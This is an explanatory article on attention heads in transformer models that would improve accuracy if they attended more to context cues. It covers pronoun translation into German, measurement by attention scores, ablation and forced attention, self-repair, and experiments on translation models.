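# Underutilised attention heads: attention that would help a model but that it does not use

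## What it means for an attention head to be underutilised

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models and translation systems. While the network processes one word of a text, a head gathers information from other words as a weighted average and passes the result on. A head is underutilised when it gives little weight to words that would improve the model's answer if the weight were higher. Attention can also fail when a head gives the right words plenty of weight but the answer does not depend on the information it gathered. Researchers look for both failures because fixing them may only require better use of the model's existing parts, rather than a larger model.

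### A pronoun that needs the previous sentence

Translating "it" from English into German can require information from an earlier sentence. English uses "it" for almost any object, but a German pronoun must match the gender of its noun: "er" for masculine, "sie" for feminine and "es" for neuter. Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, give the example "It could get tangled in your hair", which follows a sentence about a bat. The German word for bat, "Fledermaus", is feminine, so the translation has to begin with "Sie", and a model can't determine this from that sentence alone.

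A system that translates one sentence at a time can only choose a translation of "it" by how often each one occurs. In the training data Müller and colleagues used, "it" corresponded to "es" in 33 per cent of cases, to "sie" in 8 per cent and to "er" in 6 per cent (the counts include uses that refer to nothing, as in "it is raining"), so the system will tend to produce "es" whatever noun "it" refers to.

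Context-aware translation systems also receive the preceding sentences, usually both the English and the German that the system has already produced. The German is especially useful because its noun has a definite gender, which the English noun alone may leave open. If the earlier sentence had been about a baseball bat, the German noun would have been "Schläger", which is masculine, and "er" would have been right.

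A pronoun's antecedent is the noun it refers to. A context cue is the token that settles an ambiguity, and in this example the cue is the antecedent.

### How a head gathers information

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, describe it as a shared channel that lower layers write information into and higher layers read from. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every token that could come next.

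A layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network. The network processes each token separately, so only the heads can carry information between tokens. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) build their study on this fact in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*. For the gender of "Fledermaus" to affect the choice of a pronoun one sentence later, one head must carry it there, or several must carry it in stages.

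A head does this with learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by three of them yields a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector. To process token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token $j$ available to it. In the notation of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and the head computes

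$$H_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{e^{H_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{H_{im}}}.$$

$H_{ij}$ is the pre-softmax score, the raw match between query and key. The formula on the right is the softmax. It turns the raw matches into attention scores $S_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each token $i$. The head then averages the values with these scores as weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$:

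$$o_i = \Big(\sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O.$$

The result $o_i$ goes into the residual stream of token $i$.

A head can give one token more attention only by giving the others less. Suppose it can attend to four tokens, one of them "Fledermaus". If all four have a pre-softmax score of 0, each receives an attention score of 0.25. If the pre-softmax score of "Fledermaus" rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, its attention score rises to about 0.71 and the others fall to just under 0.10 each.

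The formulas also show that a head has two parts, which training can shape separately. The query and key matrices determine which tokens get the weight, and the value and output matrices determine what the head writes from them. Zheng and colleagues call these the QK and OV matrices. A head may put nearly all its weight on "Fledermaus" and still write something unrelated to gender.

### Relations and context cues

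Studying a head's behaviour on a particular problem requires specifying which tokens matter to which. A relation is a pair of token sets, written "from → to", and the attention of interest is from the tokens on the left to those on the right. The obvious relation here is "pronoun → antecedent", but a translation contains each of these words twice, once per language.

Mąka and colleagues examined models with an encoder, which processes the English text, and a decoder, which produces the German one token at a time. They picked five relations that could plausibly help:

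- English pronoun → English antecedent, inside the encoder
- German pronoun → English antecedent, from decoder to encoder
- German pronoun → English pronoun, from decoder to encoder
- German pronoun → German antecedent at the position where the model predicts it
- German pronoun → German antecedent at the position where the model receives it as input

The last two need explaining because a decoder predicts each token from the ones before it. At the position where it predicts "Fledermaus", its input is the preceding word, "eine". "Fledermaus" becomes the input one position later. Either position may hold the noun's gender, and a head can attend to one and ignore the other. For the same reason, "German pronoun" on the left of the arrow means the position where the model predicts the pronoun, since the pronoun has already been chosen by the time "Sie" is the input.

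Many newer translation systems are general language models without a separate encoder, so English and German form a single sequence. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Maastricht University, extended the list to ten relations for these models in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They did this by treating the English words, too, as both prediction and input.

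### Scoring a single pronoun

The definition of an underutilised head refers to a model that "would perform better", so it depends on how we measure performance. Ordinary translation metrics are a poor choice. BLEU, the best known, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. The wrong translation "Er könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen" shares six of its seven words with the right one. Such errors barely change scores on BLEU or on COMET, a metric computed by a trained neural network. According to Maka and colleagues, this is because few words in a typical sentence depend on context.

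Müller and colleagues' results show that BLEU and pronoun accuracy can improve by very different amounts. On the sentences of their pronoun test, the best context-aware system reached a BLEU score of 20.1, against 19.4 for the system without context, while pronoun accuracy rose from 44 to 60 per cent. With a different pair of systems, BLEU on a set of news texts improved by 1.1 points, but pronoun accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Someone comparing the two improvements by BLEU alone would have chosen the one that helped less with pronouns.

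Metrics that score whole documents do not obviously solve the problem. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, assembled incoherent Korean documents from passages by different translation systems and scored them alongside coherent ones. All 14 automatic metrics gave the two kinds equivalent scores, and the document-level metrics with the largest differences slightly favoured the incoherent version. Human readers who saw matched passages side by side picked the coherent one as the work of a single translator in 87.3 per cent of trials. The study tested consistency in general rather than pronouns specifically, but Kim and colleagues also cite Mohammed and Niculae (2025), who found that gains in document-level quality do not carry over to pronoun translation.

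Contrastive evaluation gets around this by isolating the one word in question. The tester gives the model the English sentence, the preceding sentences in both languages, and several finished German versions that differ only in the pronoun: "Sie könnte sich…", "Er könnte sich…", "Es könnte sich…". The model translates nothing. It assigns each version $y$ a probability, given the source sentence $x$ and the context $c$, by multiplying the probabilities of the version's tokens:

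$$P(y \mid x, c) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c).$$

The model counts as right on an example if it assigns the correct version a higher probability than every altered version. Accuracy is the share of examples it gets right.

ContraPro, the test set that Müller and colleagues built in this way, contains 12,000 examples from film and television subtitles, 4,000 each for "er", "sie" and "es". The antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun in 2,400 examples, in the sentence before in 7,075, and further back in the rest. Because of the equal split, a model that always prefers "es" scores only a third. The system without context came close to always preferring "es", scoring 85 per cent where that was the answer, 31 per cent for "sie" and 17 per cent for "er". Müller and colleagues also changed possessives such as "seine" to match each substituted pronoun, because otherwise a model could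 have rejected a wrong version for its bad grammar without using the context.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A model that ranks "Sie" above "Er" and "Es" might produce an entirely different sentence when translating freely. The test also uses a correct reference translation as the German context, whereas in real use the context would be the model's own earlier output, including any errors. Contrastive accuracy is therefore good evidence about whether a model can use a context cue, but weaker evidence about the translations a user would get.

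### Attending, needed, helpful

Given a relation and a measure of accuracy, we can ask three questions about a head: whether it attends to the relation, whether the task needs that attention, and whether more attention would help. Maka and colleagues use the average attention score for the first question. For the other two, they override the head during a run and fix its total attention on the chosen tokens at a value $C$. The task needs the attention if accuracy falls at $C = 0.01$, and more attention would help if accuracy rises at $C = 0.99$.

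The answers can differ. The four heads below and their numbers are invented. They belong to a model that gets 80 per cent of pronouns right without any intervention.

| Invented head | Average attention to the antecedent | Accuracy at C = 0.01 | Accuracy at C = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 72% | 80% |
| B | 0.70 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 0.03 | 80% | 84% |
| D | 0.35 | 75% | 83% |

Head A does useful work and already does about as much of it as it can. Head B has exactly the same attention pattern, but removing its attention does not hurt the model's performance. Head C almost ignores the antecedent, and the model would gain four points if the head attended to it. Head D contributes something now and could contribute more. Anyone who inspected only the attention scores would have ranked A and B equal and dismissed C.

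Mąka and colleagues introduced the word "underutilized" in December 2024 for cases like head C. They applied it to heads whose models could do better "if only the heads would attend one of the relations more strongly". Such a head isn't idle. Attention scores always sum to 1, so head C must attend to something, perhaps something that another task requires. A head is also underutilised only with respect to a particular relation. The same head can be underutilised for "German pronoun → German antecedent" and fully used for some other pair of tokens.

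### Unattended evidence and unused evidence

Heads B and C illustrate the two situations that matter most for improving a model through its attention. Head C does not attend to useful information that is in the text. With head B, the information is attended but unused, meaning that the head attends to it but the answer does not measurably depend on it.

The same treatment will not work on both heads, as a rough calculation shows. Let $g$ be how strongly the antecedent's value, after the output matrix, favours "sie" over "er" per unit of attention. The head's direct push towards "sie" is roughly $S \times g$, in units where a push of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose head C has $g = 4$. At its normal attention of 0.03, the push is 0.12, which raises the odds of "sie" by 13 per cent. At 0.99, the push is 3.96, which raises the odds more than fiftyfold. Suppose head B has $g = 0.05$.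 Its push is 0.035 at normal attention and 0.05 at 0.99, which is negligible in both cases. This calculation omits what later layers do with the head's output and what the head stops carrying from other tokens, but the difference between the heads is clear. Head C needs to attend more to the antecedent, and changing its queries and keys can achieve that. Head B already attends mostly to the antecedent, so a repair would have to change what the head writes or how later layers respond to it.

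Head B may not need any repair. A small $g$ would explain its numbers, but several heads may instead deliver the same information, so that losing any one of them has no visible effect. Texts also often supply the evidence more than once. Müller and colleagues give the exchange "What's with the door? It won't open. Is it locked?" The German for "door", "Tür", is feminine, but by the last sentence a model need not go back as far as the noun, because the middle sentence already contains "sie" in German. In such cases the model uses the gender but can do without this particular route to it. The Maastricht group suggested in 2024 that heads that attend without effect serve other tasks, and in 2026 that the model has redundant heads. A test on a single head cannot separate redundancy from real neglect. The distinction starts to matter when the model gets the pronoun wrong, because then no other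 route has led it to the right one either.

The same difficulty arises outside translation. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, consider a model that looks at a photograph of a red traffic light and answers "green". Either the model's internal vectors never contained the colour, or they contained it and the model failed to use it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but the first calls for better processing of the image and the second for better use of the information already extracted. This distinction differs from the one between attended and unattended evidence, because a token's vector can contain a fact without any head giving that token much weight. Some of the unused evidence in *Encoded but Unused* may therefore be unattended, as with head C. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) comes closer to head B, with image models that focus on the right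 region and still answer wrongly. For text, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that correct values can still be recovered from a model's final layer on trials that the model gets wrong.

The boundary between the two situations is not always sharp. Head D's attention to the antecedent is already substantial, at 0.35, but the model still improves when that weight is increased. A moderate push towards "sie" may be too weak to overcome a strong general preference for "es". For a head like this, an engineer cannot tell from the attention score whether to change the attention weight or what the head writes, and needs an intervention to find out.

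## Measuring what a head attends to and whether the model depends on it

The simplest measurement of a head is its average attention score on a relation. For each example, a researcher adds up the scores that the head gives to the tokens on the right of the arrow, then averages these sums over the test set. The model already computes these scores when it runs, so one pass over the examples is enough to measure every head on every relation.

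The average has to be compared with a baseline, such as evenly spread attention. A head that spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens would give each 0.005, so an average of 0.03 on the antecedent is small but still six times the even share. Relations with several tokens on the right also tend to collect more attention than relations with one. With these allowances, the score reliably shows where a head attends, but not whether the answer depends on that attention, because it is measured before the head applies the attention to its values and later layers process the result.

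### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about what attention weights reveal began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Both papers drew their main conclusions from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. A single attention layer averaged the vectors of all the words, and the model used that average to classify the text, for example as a positive or negative film review.

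Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should not produce the same prediction. Neither condition held up well. Attention correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures and with the effect of deleting each word in turn, although those two agreed with each other. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of each trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. They shuffled the weights, and they also searched for weights as different as possible that left the prediction almost unchanged, which were easy to find. In one review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances", they could move all the attention to an arbitrary word and the model still rated the review positive with a score above 0.998.

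Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had inserted weights directly, separately for each review, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. They also had a lot of freedom in choosing the weights, since an average film review has 179 of them and the prediction is a single number. Finding a second explanation also does not make the original one false.

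Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments gave some support to both sides. They first trained models with equal attention weights on every word. On a news-topic task, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned attention. Shuffling the attention of such a model proves little, because equal weights work almost as well. But on a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

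Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention, and these imitators had F1 scores on par with the originals. But a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours usually performed poorly when given the imitators' attention weights. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's, but on a task about types of anaemia, the imitator's weights did as well as the original's. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter, even though a model can reach the same predictions with a different attention pattern.

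The two papers differ more over what counts as an explanation than over data. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of what produced the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a plausible account could also be useful, but they too warned against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. They thought earlier work had largely failed to establish whether high attention weights on certain words lead a model to its prediction.

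### Comparing right and wrong answers

One way to connect attention to performance is to compare the examples a model gets right with those it gets wrong. If the model needs a piece of text, we might expect it to attend more to that text on the examples it gets right.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found the opposite in ten language models. Their questions have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the right answer is yes even if X is false. For false claims, they measured the share of attention from the prompt's last token that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, the claim received more attention before wrong answers than before right ones, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. In Qwen 3.5 27B, the share was 0.057 before wrong answers and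 0.035 before right ones. Differences in claim length did not explain this.

This is probably because the models were checking whether X is true instead of answering the question. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to fact-check, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over the ten models and four verbs such as "believe" and "think". The extra attention might have caused the errors, or fact-checking might have caused both.

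To find out, they lowered the pre-softmax scores from the answer's tokens to the claim in every head. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on true and false claims combined rose from 73.9 to 82.4 per cent, while accuracy on a separate question, whether X is true, fell by only about one point. None of the other nine models clearly improved, so the intervention confirmed a causal role in only one model, although the correlation was nearly universal. The intervention may have missed a causal role in other models, because the prompt's tokens could still attend to the claim and pass its content on.

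Attention can also be almost the same whether the model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to mention a given word. It reports that, where most failures occurred, the forbidden word's mention in the instruction received an average of 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few of them.

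### Weighting attention by the value vectors

A better estimate of what a head moves takes its values into account. In the notation of the previous section, token $j$ contributes $S_{ij}\,v_j W_O$ to the head's output at token $i$, and the length of that contribution is

$$\lVert S_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert = S_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert.$$

Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this kind of measure in 2020. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists it among the remedies for the problems with reading raw attention weights.

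A made-up attention head shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose the model is about to choose a pronoun for "Fledermaus". The head's value vectors have only two entries, the output matrix leaves them unchanged, and the first entry measures the push towards "sie".

| Token | Attention score | Value vector | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 0.90 | (0.02, −0.01) | (0.018, −0.009) | 0.02 |
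| "Fledermaus" | 0.06 | (3, 1) | (0.18, 0.06) | 0.19 |
| "eine" | 0.04 | (0.5, −1) | (0.02, −0.04) | 0.04 |

The start marker receives 90 per cent of the attention but contributes 0.018 of a total push of 0.218, while "Fledermaus" receives 6 per cent and contributes 0.18. Even if the start marker received all the head's attention, the push would be only 0.02.

This pattern is common in real models. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention despite having little meaning. Its value vector is often close to zero. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that has no useful information to add can place its weight on the sink and output almost nothing.

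Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that looking for attention sinks misses many inactive heads. They compared twelve ways of scoring inactivity in 14 models. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they set to zero the output of every head that a given score marked as inactive. When they selected heads by attention to the first token, they could switch off 4.61 per cent of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. With the best of the other eleven scores for each model, they could switch off 12.18 per cent. Choosing the best score afterwards inflates that figure somewhat, but one score, the length of a head's output relative to others in its layer, was best in eight of the 14 models.

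The attention-based score was also less stable across tests. To mark 15 per cent of heads as inactive in one OLMo 2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold on first-token attention at 0.077 for MMLU but 0.265 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The threshold on output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on three tests.

"Inactive" here describes a head on a particular input, because the same head may be idle on encyclopaedia text but needed for computer code. A head can also be useful even if its attention pattern ignores the content of the text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 124 million parameters and, halfway through, fixed the attention patterns of a quarter of its heads, so that position alone determined the scores. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text,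 was only 0.77 per cent higher at the end. Removing the same heads did more damage after the same amount of training text. The model hardly needed those heads' queries and keys, but it still benefited from the values they mixed.

Output length also ignores direction. If the value vector of "Fledermaus" were (0, 3.2), its contribution would be about as long as before but would not help the model predict "sie". Only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on the head's output.

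### Removing a head

The most direct intervention is ablation, which in its simplest form means replacing a head's output with zeros and testing the model again. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this to each head of an English-to-French transformer. Only eight of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads changed the BLEU score significantly when removed, and four of those removals improved it.

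Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model, but this did not mean that most could be removed together. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could take out about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and about 40 per cent of those in BERT, a language model for classification tasks, before performance fell sharply. Most layers could function with a single head, but reducing the decoder's last layer of attention to the source text to one head lowered the BLEU score by at least 13.5 points, from a base of 36.05. BLEU also barely reflects pronoun choice, so a head that Michel and colleagues counted as redundant could have been important for choosing "il" or "elle".

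The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's output. Instead of zeros, researchers often use the head's average output over many texts, or its output on a different text. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these methods remove different amounts of the signal, and that the amount removed by zeros or averages varies from one prompt to the next. Two researchers who ablate the same head in different ways may therefore get different results even if neither made a mistake.

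### Forcing attention to near zero

Ablation removes everything a head writes, including what it gathered from tokens outside the relation. Forced attention at $C = 0.01$ is more specific because the head still works but puts almost none of its attention on the chosen tokens.

The other tokens receive the rest of the attention in proportion to their existing shares. In the example above, forcing the start marker from 0.90 to 0.01 would raise "Fledermaus" from 0.06 to about 0.59, and the push towards "sie" would grow ninefold. The output would change greatly even though the start marker had contributed almost nothing to it. A fall in accuracy at $C = 0.01$ is good evidence that the model depends on the relation, but the fall reflects both the loss of one token's information and the extra weight on all the others.

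Maka and colleagues used forced attention to examine heads that already attend strongly to a relation but don't improve the model when they attend to it more. One such head, 14-9 (layer 14, head 9) of EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual model, attends from the translated pronoun to the English one. Another, head 24-9, attends to the context cue in the translation when the ambiguous word is an auxiliary, such as a "did" that stands for an earlier verb. These heads might already help the model as much as they can. If so, forcing their attention above its usual score should leave accuracy unchanged, and forcing it below that score should reduce accuracy.

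Maka and colleagues therefore forced each head to eleven values of $C$ between 0.01 and 0.99, in translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Accuracy did not change significantly at any value. For head 14-9 on the German pronoun test, accuracy dropped slightly more at low values than elsewhere, but the drop stayed within the margin of error. Neither head is necessary for the choice the test measures, despite its high attention scores. Both are real examples of head B in the previous section's invented table.

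Maka and colleagues suspect that head 14-9 is redundant, because head 15-9 also attends from the translated pronoun to the English one. Another explanation is possible, because contrastive evaluation gives the model only versions that contain a pronoun. If head 14-9 only signalled that "it" is the next word to translate, its output would support "er", "sie" and "es" equally. Removing it could then harm free translation without changing contrastive accuracy.

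These results settle a narrow part of the 2019 dispute. The EuroLLM heads show that a high attention score does not establish that a model depends on the information. They do not show that attention is generally irrelevant to a model's answers, since forcing other heads in the same model to attend more does change its accuracy. The objection that a trained model would not produce hand-set weights also applies to forced attention. The method shows how an existing model responds to different weights, but not whether a model can learn them.

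The experiments also show a weakness in Jain and Wallace's argument from unchanged predictions. In an LSTM, each word's vector contains information from its neighbours, so two very different sets of attention weights can gather much the same information. If changing the weights or ablating a head leaves a prediction unchanged, the information may have been unimportant, or the model may have obtained it another way.

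### Why removing a head may have no effect

Heads often overlap. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a linear combination of five other heads' keys reproduces on average 76 per cent of the variation in a given head's keys. This overlap develops during training, since before training one head's keys predict less than 5 per cent of the variation in another's.

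But similar keys do not make two heads interchangeable. In OLMo 2, the matrices that produce the values stayed almost unrelated from head to head throughout training. When the researchers saved memory by reconstructing some heads from others, reconstructing the values harmed the models considerably more than reconstructing the keys. Heads may therefore use much the same information to select tokens but write different things from those tokens.

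Other heads can also change their behaviour when one is missing, which researchers call self-repair. The standard example uses GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads are largely responsible for writing the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured in raw scores before the final softmax, by only 0.28 from an original 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

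Testing these heads one at a time would underestimate both groups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every single-head measurement on the intact model. Their method measures the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the three main heads in place and then with them removed, and ranks heads by how much that effect grows. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking from the intact model and 50 per cent for guessing. The method no longer found the backups when the researchers replaced the three main heads in this test with other sets of three whose removal did equal damage, so it was not simply detecting damage to the model.

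Besides the backups, some of the compensation comes from heads that lower the logit of whichever name GPT-2 small is about to predict. When the main heads are removed, these suppressing heads attend less to the name and lower its logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to two such heads.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that what looks like repair is generally a counterweight that was already at work. Their formula for a later component's contribution to the answer is

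$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from the component under test: 1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. The constant "own" is the part that does not depend on this signal. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component opposes the signal in the intact model and eases off steadily as the signal weakens. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 components they tested had a $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the formula, all of them counterweights.

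This is strong evidence that some backups are already active before a failure. It is weaker as a complete account of self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues selected their components by the words they promote or suppress, and the straight line holds only between the intact and the reversed signal. Whichever account is right, the damage from removing a single head can be smaller than the head's contribution.

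*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds self-repair across model sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers, but the repair is incomplete and usually leaves a small loss. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten heads that retrieve earlier information are removed one by one from Pythia-410M, the backup response grows and the suppression of copied words weakens. By the tenth head, there is almost no suppression left to release. Compensation that runs out in this way may partly explain why Michel and colleagues could remove many heads harmlessly before performance collapsed.

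For the unresponsive EuroLLM heads, a more informative experiment would force heads 14-9 and 15-9 to near zero together. If accuracy fell by much more than the sum of the two separate changes, each head was compensating for the loss of the other. If accuracy stayed the same, redundancy between these two heads would be an unlikely explanation, though a third head could still be carrying the information.

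## What happens when a head is forced to attend

In 2024, Mąka and colleagues set each head's attention in several translation models close to zero and then close to one, for each relation that might help the models choose pronouns. For a head that seldom attends to the antecedent, only the high setting is informative, because there is almost no attention to remove. Some heads largely ignored the antecedent, and the models chose pronouns more accurately when those heads were forced to attend to it.

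### Giving the cue an exact share

Suppose a model is about to predict a pronoun, and an experimenter wants one head to place a total attention of $C$ on $n$ chosen tokens, split equally among them. The experimenter leaves the pre-softmax scores of all the other tokens alone and gives each chosen token the same new score $x$. Let $R$ be the other tokens' part of the softmax denominator:

$$R = \sum_{k \text{ not chosen}} e^{H_{ik}}.$$

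After the softmax, the chosen tokens together receive $n e^x$ divided by the whole denominator, and this has to equal $C$:

$$\frac{n e^{x}}{n e^{x} + R} = C.$$

Multiplying out gives $n e^x (1 - C) = C R$. Dividing by $n(1-C)$ and taking the logarithm gives the new score:

$$x = \log\left(\frac{C}{n(1-C)} \sum_{k \text{ not chosen}} e^{H_{ik}}\right).$$

Substituting $n e^x = CR/(1-C)$ back into the softmax confirms the result. The denominator becomes $CR/(1-C) + R = R/(1-C)$, so the chosen tokens together receive exactly $C$.

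For example, a head might attend to four tokens, with a pre-softmax score of 0 for the context cue and scores of 1, 1 and 2 for the others. The exponential of the cue's score is 1, and those of the other scores are 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to $R \approx 12.83$. The cue therefore starts with 1/13.83, or about 7 per cent, of the attention. Raising its share to $C = 0.5$ requires a score of $\log 12.83 \approx 2.55$, and raising it to $C = 0.99$ requires a score of $\log(99 \times 12.83) \approx 7.15$.

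| Setting | Cue's pre-softmax score | Attention to the cue | Attention to each token with score 1 | Attention to the token with score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0.072 | 0.197 | 0.534 |
| C = 0.01 | −2.04 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.570 |
| C = 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.500 | 0.106 | 0.288 |
| C = 0.99 | 7.15 | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The formula does not include the cue's original score, so the cue receives the same share of attention in every example, whether the head would have given it 2 per cent or 80 per cent. The size of the change therefore differs between examples. The experimenter can set $C$ as close to 0 or 1 as they like, but not to exactly 0 or 1, because the score would then have to be infinite.

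A noun often consists of several tokens. If the tokenizer splits "Fledermaus" into two tokens, each receives half of $C$, and any preference the head had for one of them disappears. The experimenter changes the head's attention only at the position where the model predicts the pronoun. The model's weights stay the same, and later layers process the altered output as usual.

### Why a gain is easier to interpret than a loss

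A little algebra shows what forcing does to the head's output. Let $v$ be the cue's value vector after the output matrix, and let $r$ be the average of the other tokens' vectors, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. If the head normally gives the cue a score of $S$, its output is $Sv + (1-S)r$. Forcing changes this to $Cv + (1-C)r$. The difference is

$$(C - S)(v - r).$$

The low setting has little effect on heads that ignore the cue because the factor $C - S$ is then close to zero. If $S$ is 0.03, forcing the head to 0.99 changes the score by 0.96, but forcing it to 0.01 changes it by only 0.02.

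The factor $v - r$ is the difference between the cue's effect and the average effect of the tokens it displaces. Suppose the cue pushes the model towards the right pronoun with a strength of 2, and the other tokens push in the same direction with an average strength of 3, perhaps because one of them is an earlier "sie" for the same noun. The head's total push is 2.93 at $S = 0.07$ but only 2.01 at $C = 0.99$, so accuracy may well fall even though the cue is helpful. A loss at 0.99 can therefore mean that the cue pushes the model towards the wrong pronoun, or just that the head's attention to other tokens was useful. Mąka and colleagues disregard such losses for this reason, as well as gains at 0.01.

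A gain at 0.99 means that the cue helped the model more than the mixture of tokens it replaced. An engineer who redirects the head also replaces that mixture with the cue.

Even so, a gain does not prove that the head supplied the noun's gender. The other tokens a head attends to might always push the model towards "es", while the antecedent's value for that head is close to zero. Forcing this head onto the antecedent would then remove the push towards "es" and correct some of the examples that require "er" or "sie", without adding any information about gender. If forcing the same head onto an unrelated token raised accuracy just as much, the antecedent would not be the reason for the gain. Mąka and colleagues do not report this control, but a comparison between two positions of the same noun, described below, partly replaces it.

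Researchers also use attention patching, which copies a head's attention scores from one run of the model into another. Patching can only supply scores that the head produced on some text, so it is a poor test of a head that seldom attends to the cue. Maka and colleagues note that forced attention requires the researcher to specify a relation in advance but can measure the benefit of increased attention.

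### The models and the tests

Mąka and colleagues began with two existing translation models. One, OPUS-MT for English to German, is small, with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight heads in each attention module. The other is a reduced version of NLLB-200, a model from Meta's No Language Left Behind project that translates between many languages. This version has about 600 million parameters, with 12 encoder layers, 12 decoder layers and 16 heads per module.

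Both models had learned to translate one sentence at a time. To make them context-aware, the researchers trained them further on IWSLT 2017, a collection of translated talks, with the preceding sentences joined to the current one in both languages. One version of OPUS-MT used up to one preceding sentence and another used up to three. The NLLB-200 version used up to one. The researchers also kept the original models for comparison.

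For German they used ContraPro, with its 12,000 examples. For French they used the Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset (LCPT), which has 14,000 examples from the same kind of source, film and television subtitles. These were the accuracies before any forcing:

| Model | Preceding sentences | German (ContraPro) | French (LCPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0 | 81.46%* | – |
| OPUS-MT | 1 | 78.35% | – |
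| OPUS-MT | 3 | 79.08% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 0 | 80.88%* | 95.02%* |
| NLLB-200 | 1 | 77.95% | 91.89% |

\* Only on examples whose antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun.

The sentence-level models look better only because they had an easier test. The researchers tested them on the 2,400 German and 5,986 French examples that a model can solve without context, but tested the context-aware models on all the examples. In 2,525 examples from the full German set, the antecedent is at least two sentences back, so no head can attend to it in a model that receives only one preceding sentence. With three preceding sentences, the antecedent is missing from only 442.

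The study covers the five relations listed earlier: one in the encoder, two in the cross-attention from the German text to the English, and two in the decoder, one for each position of the German antecedent.

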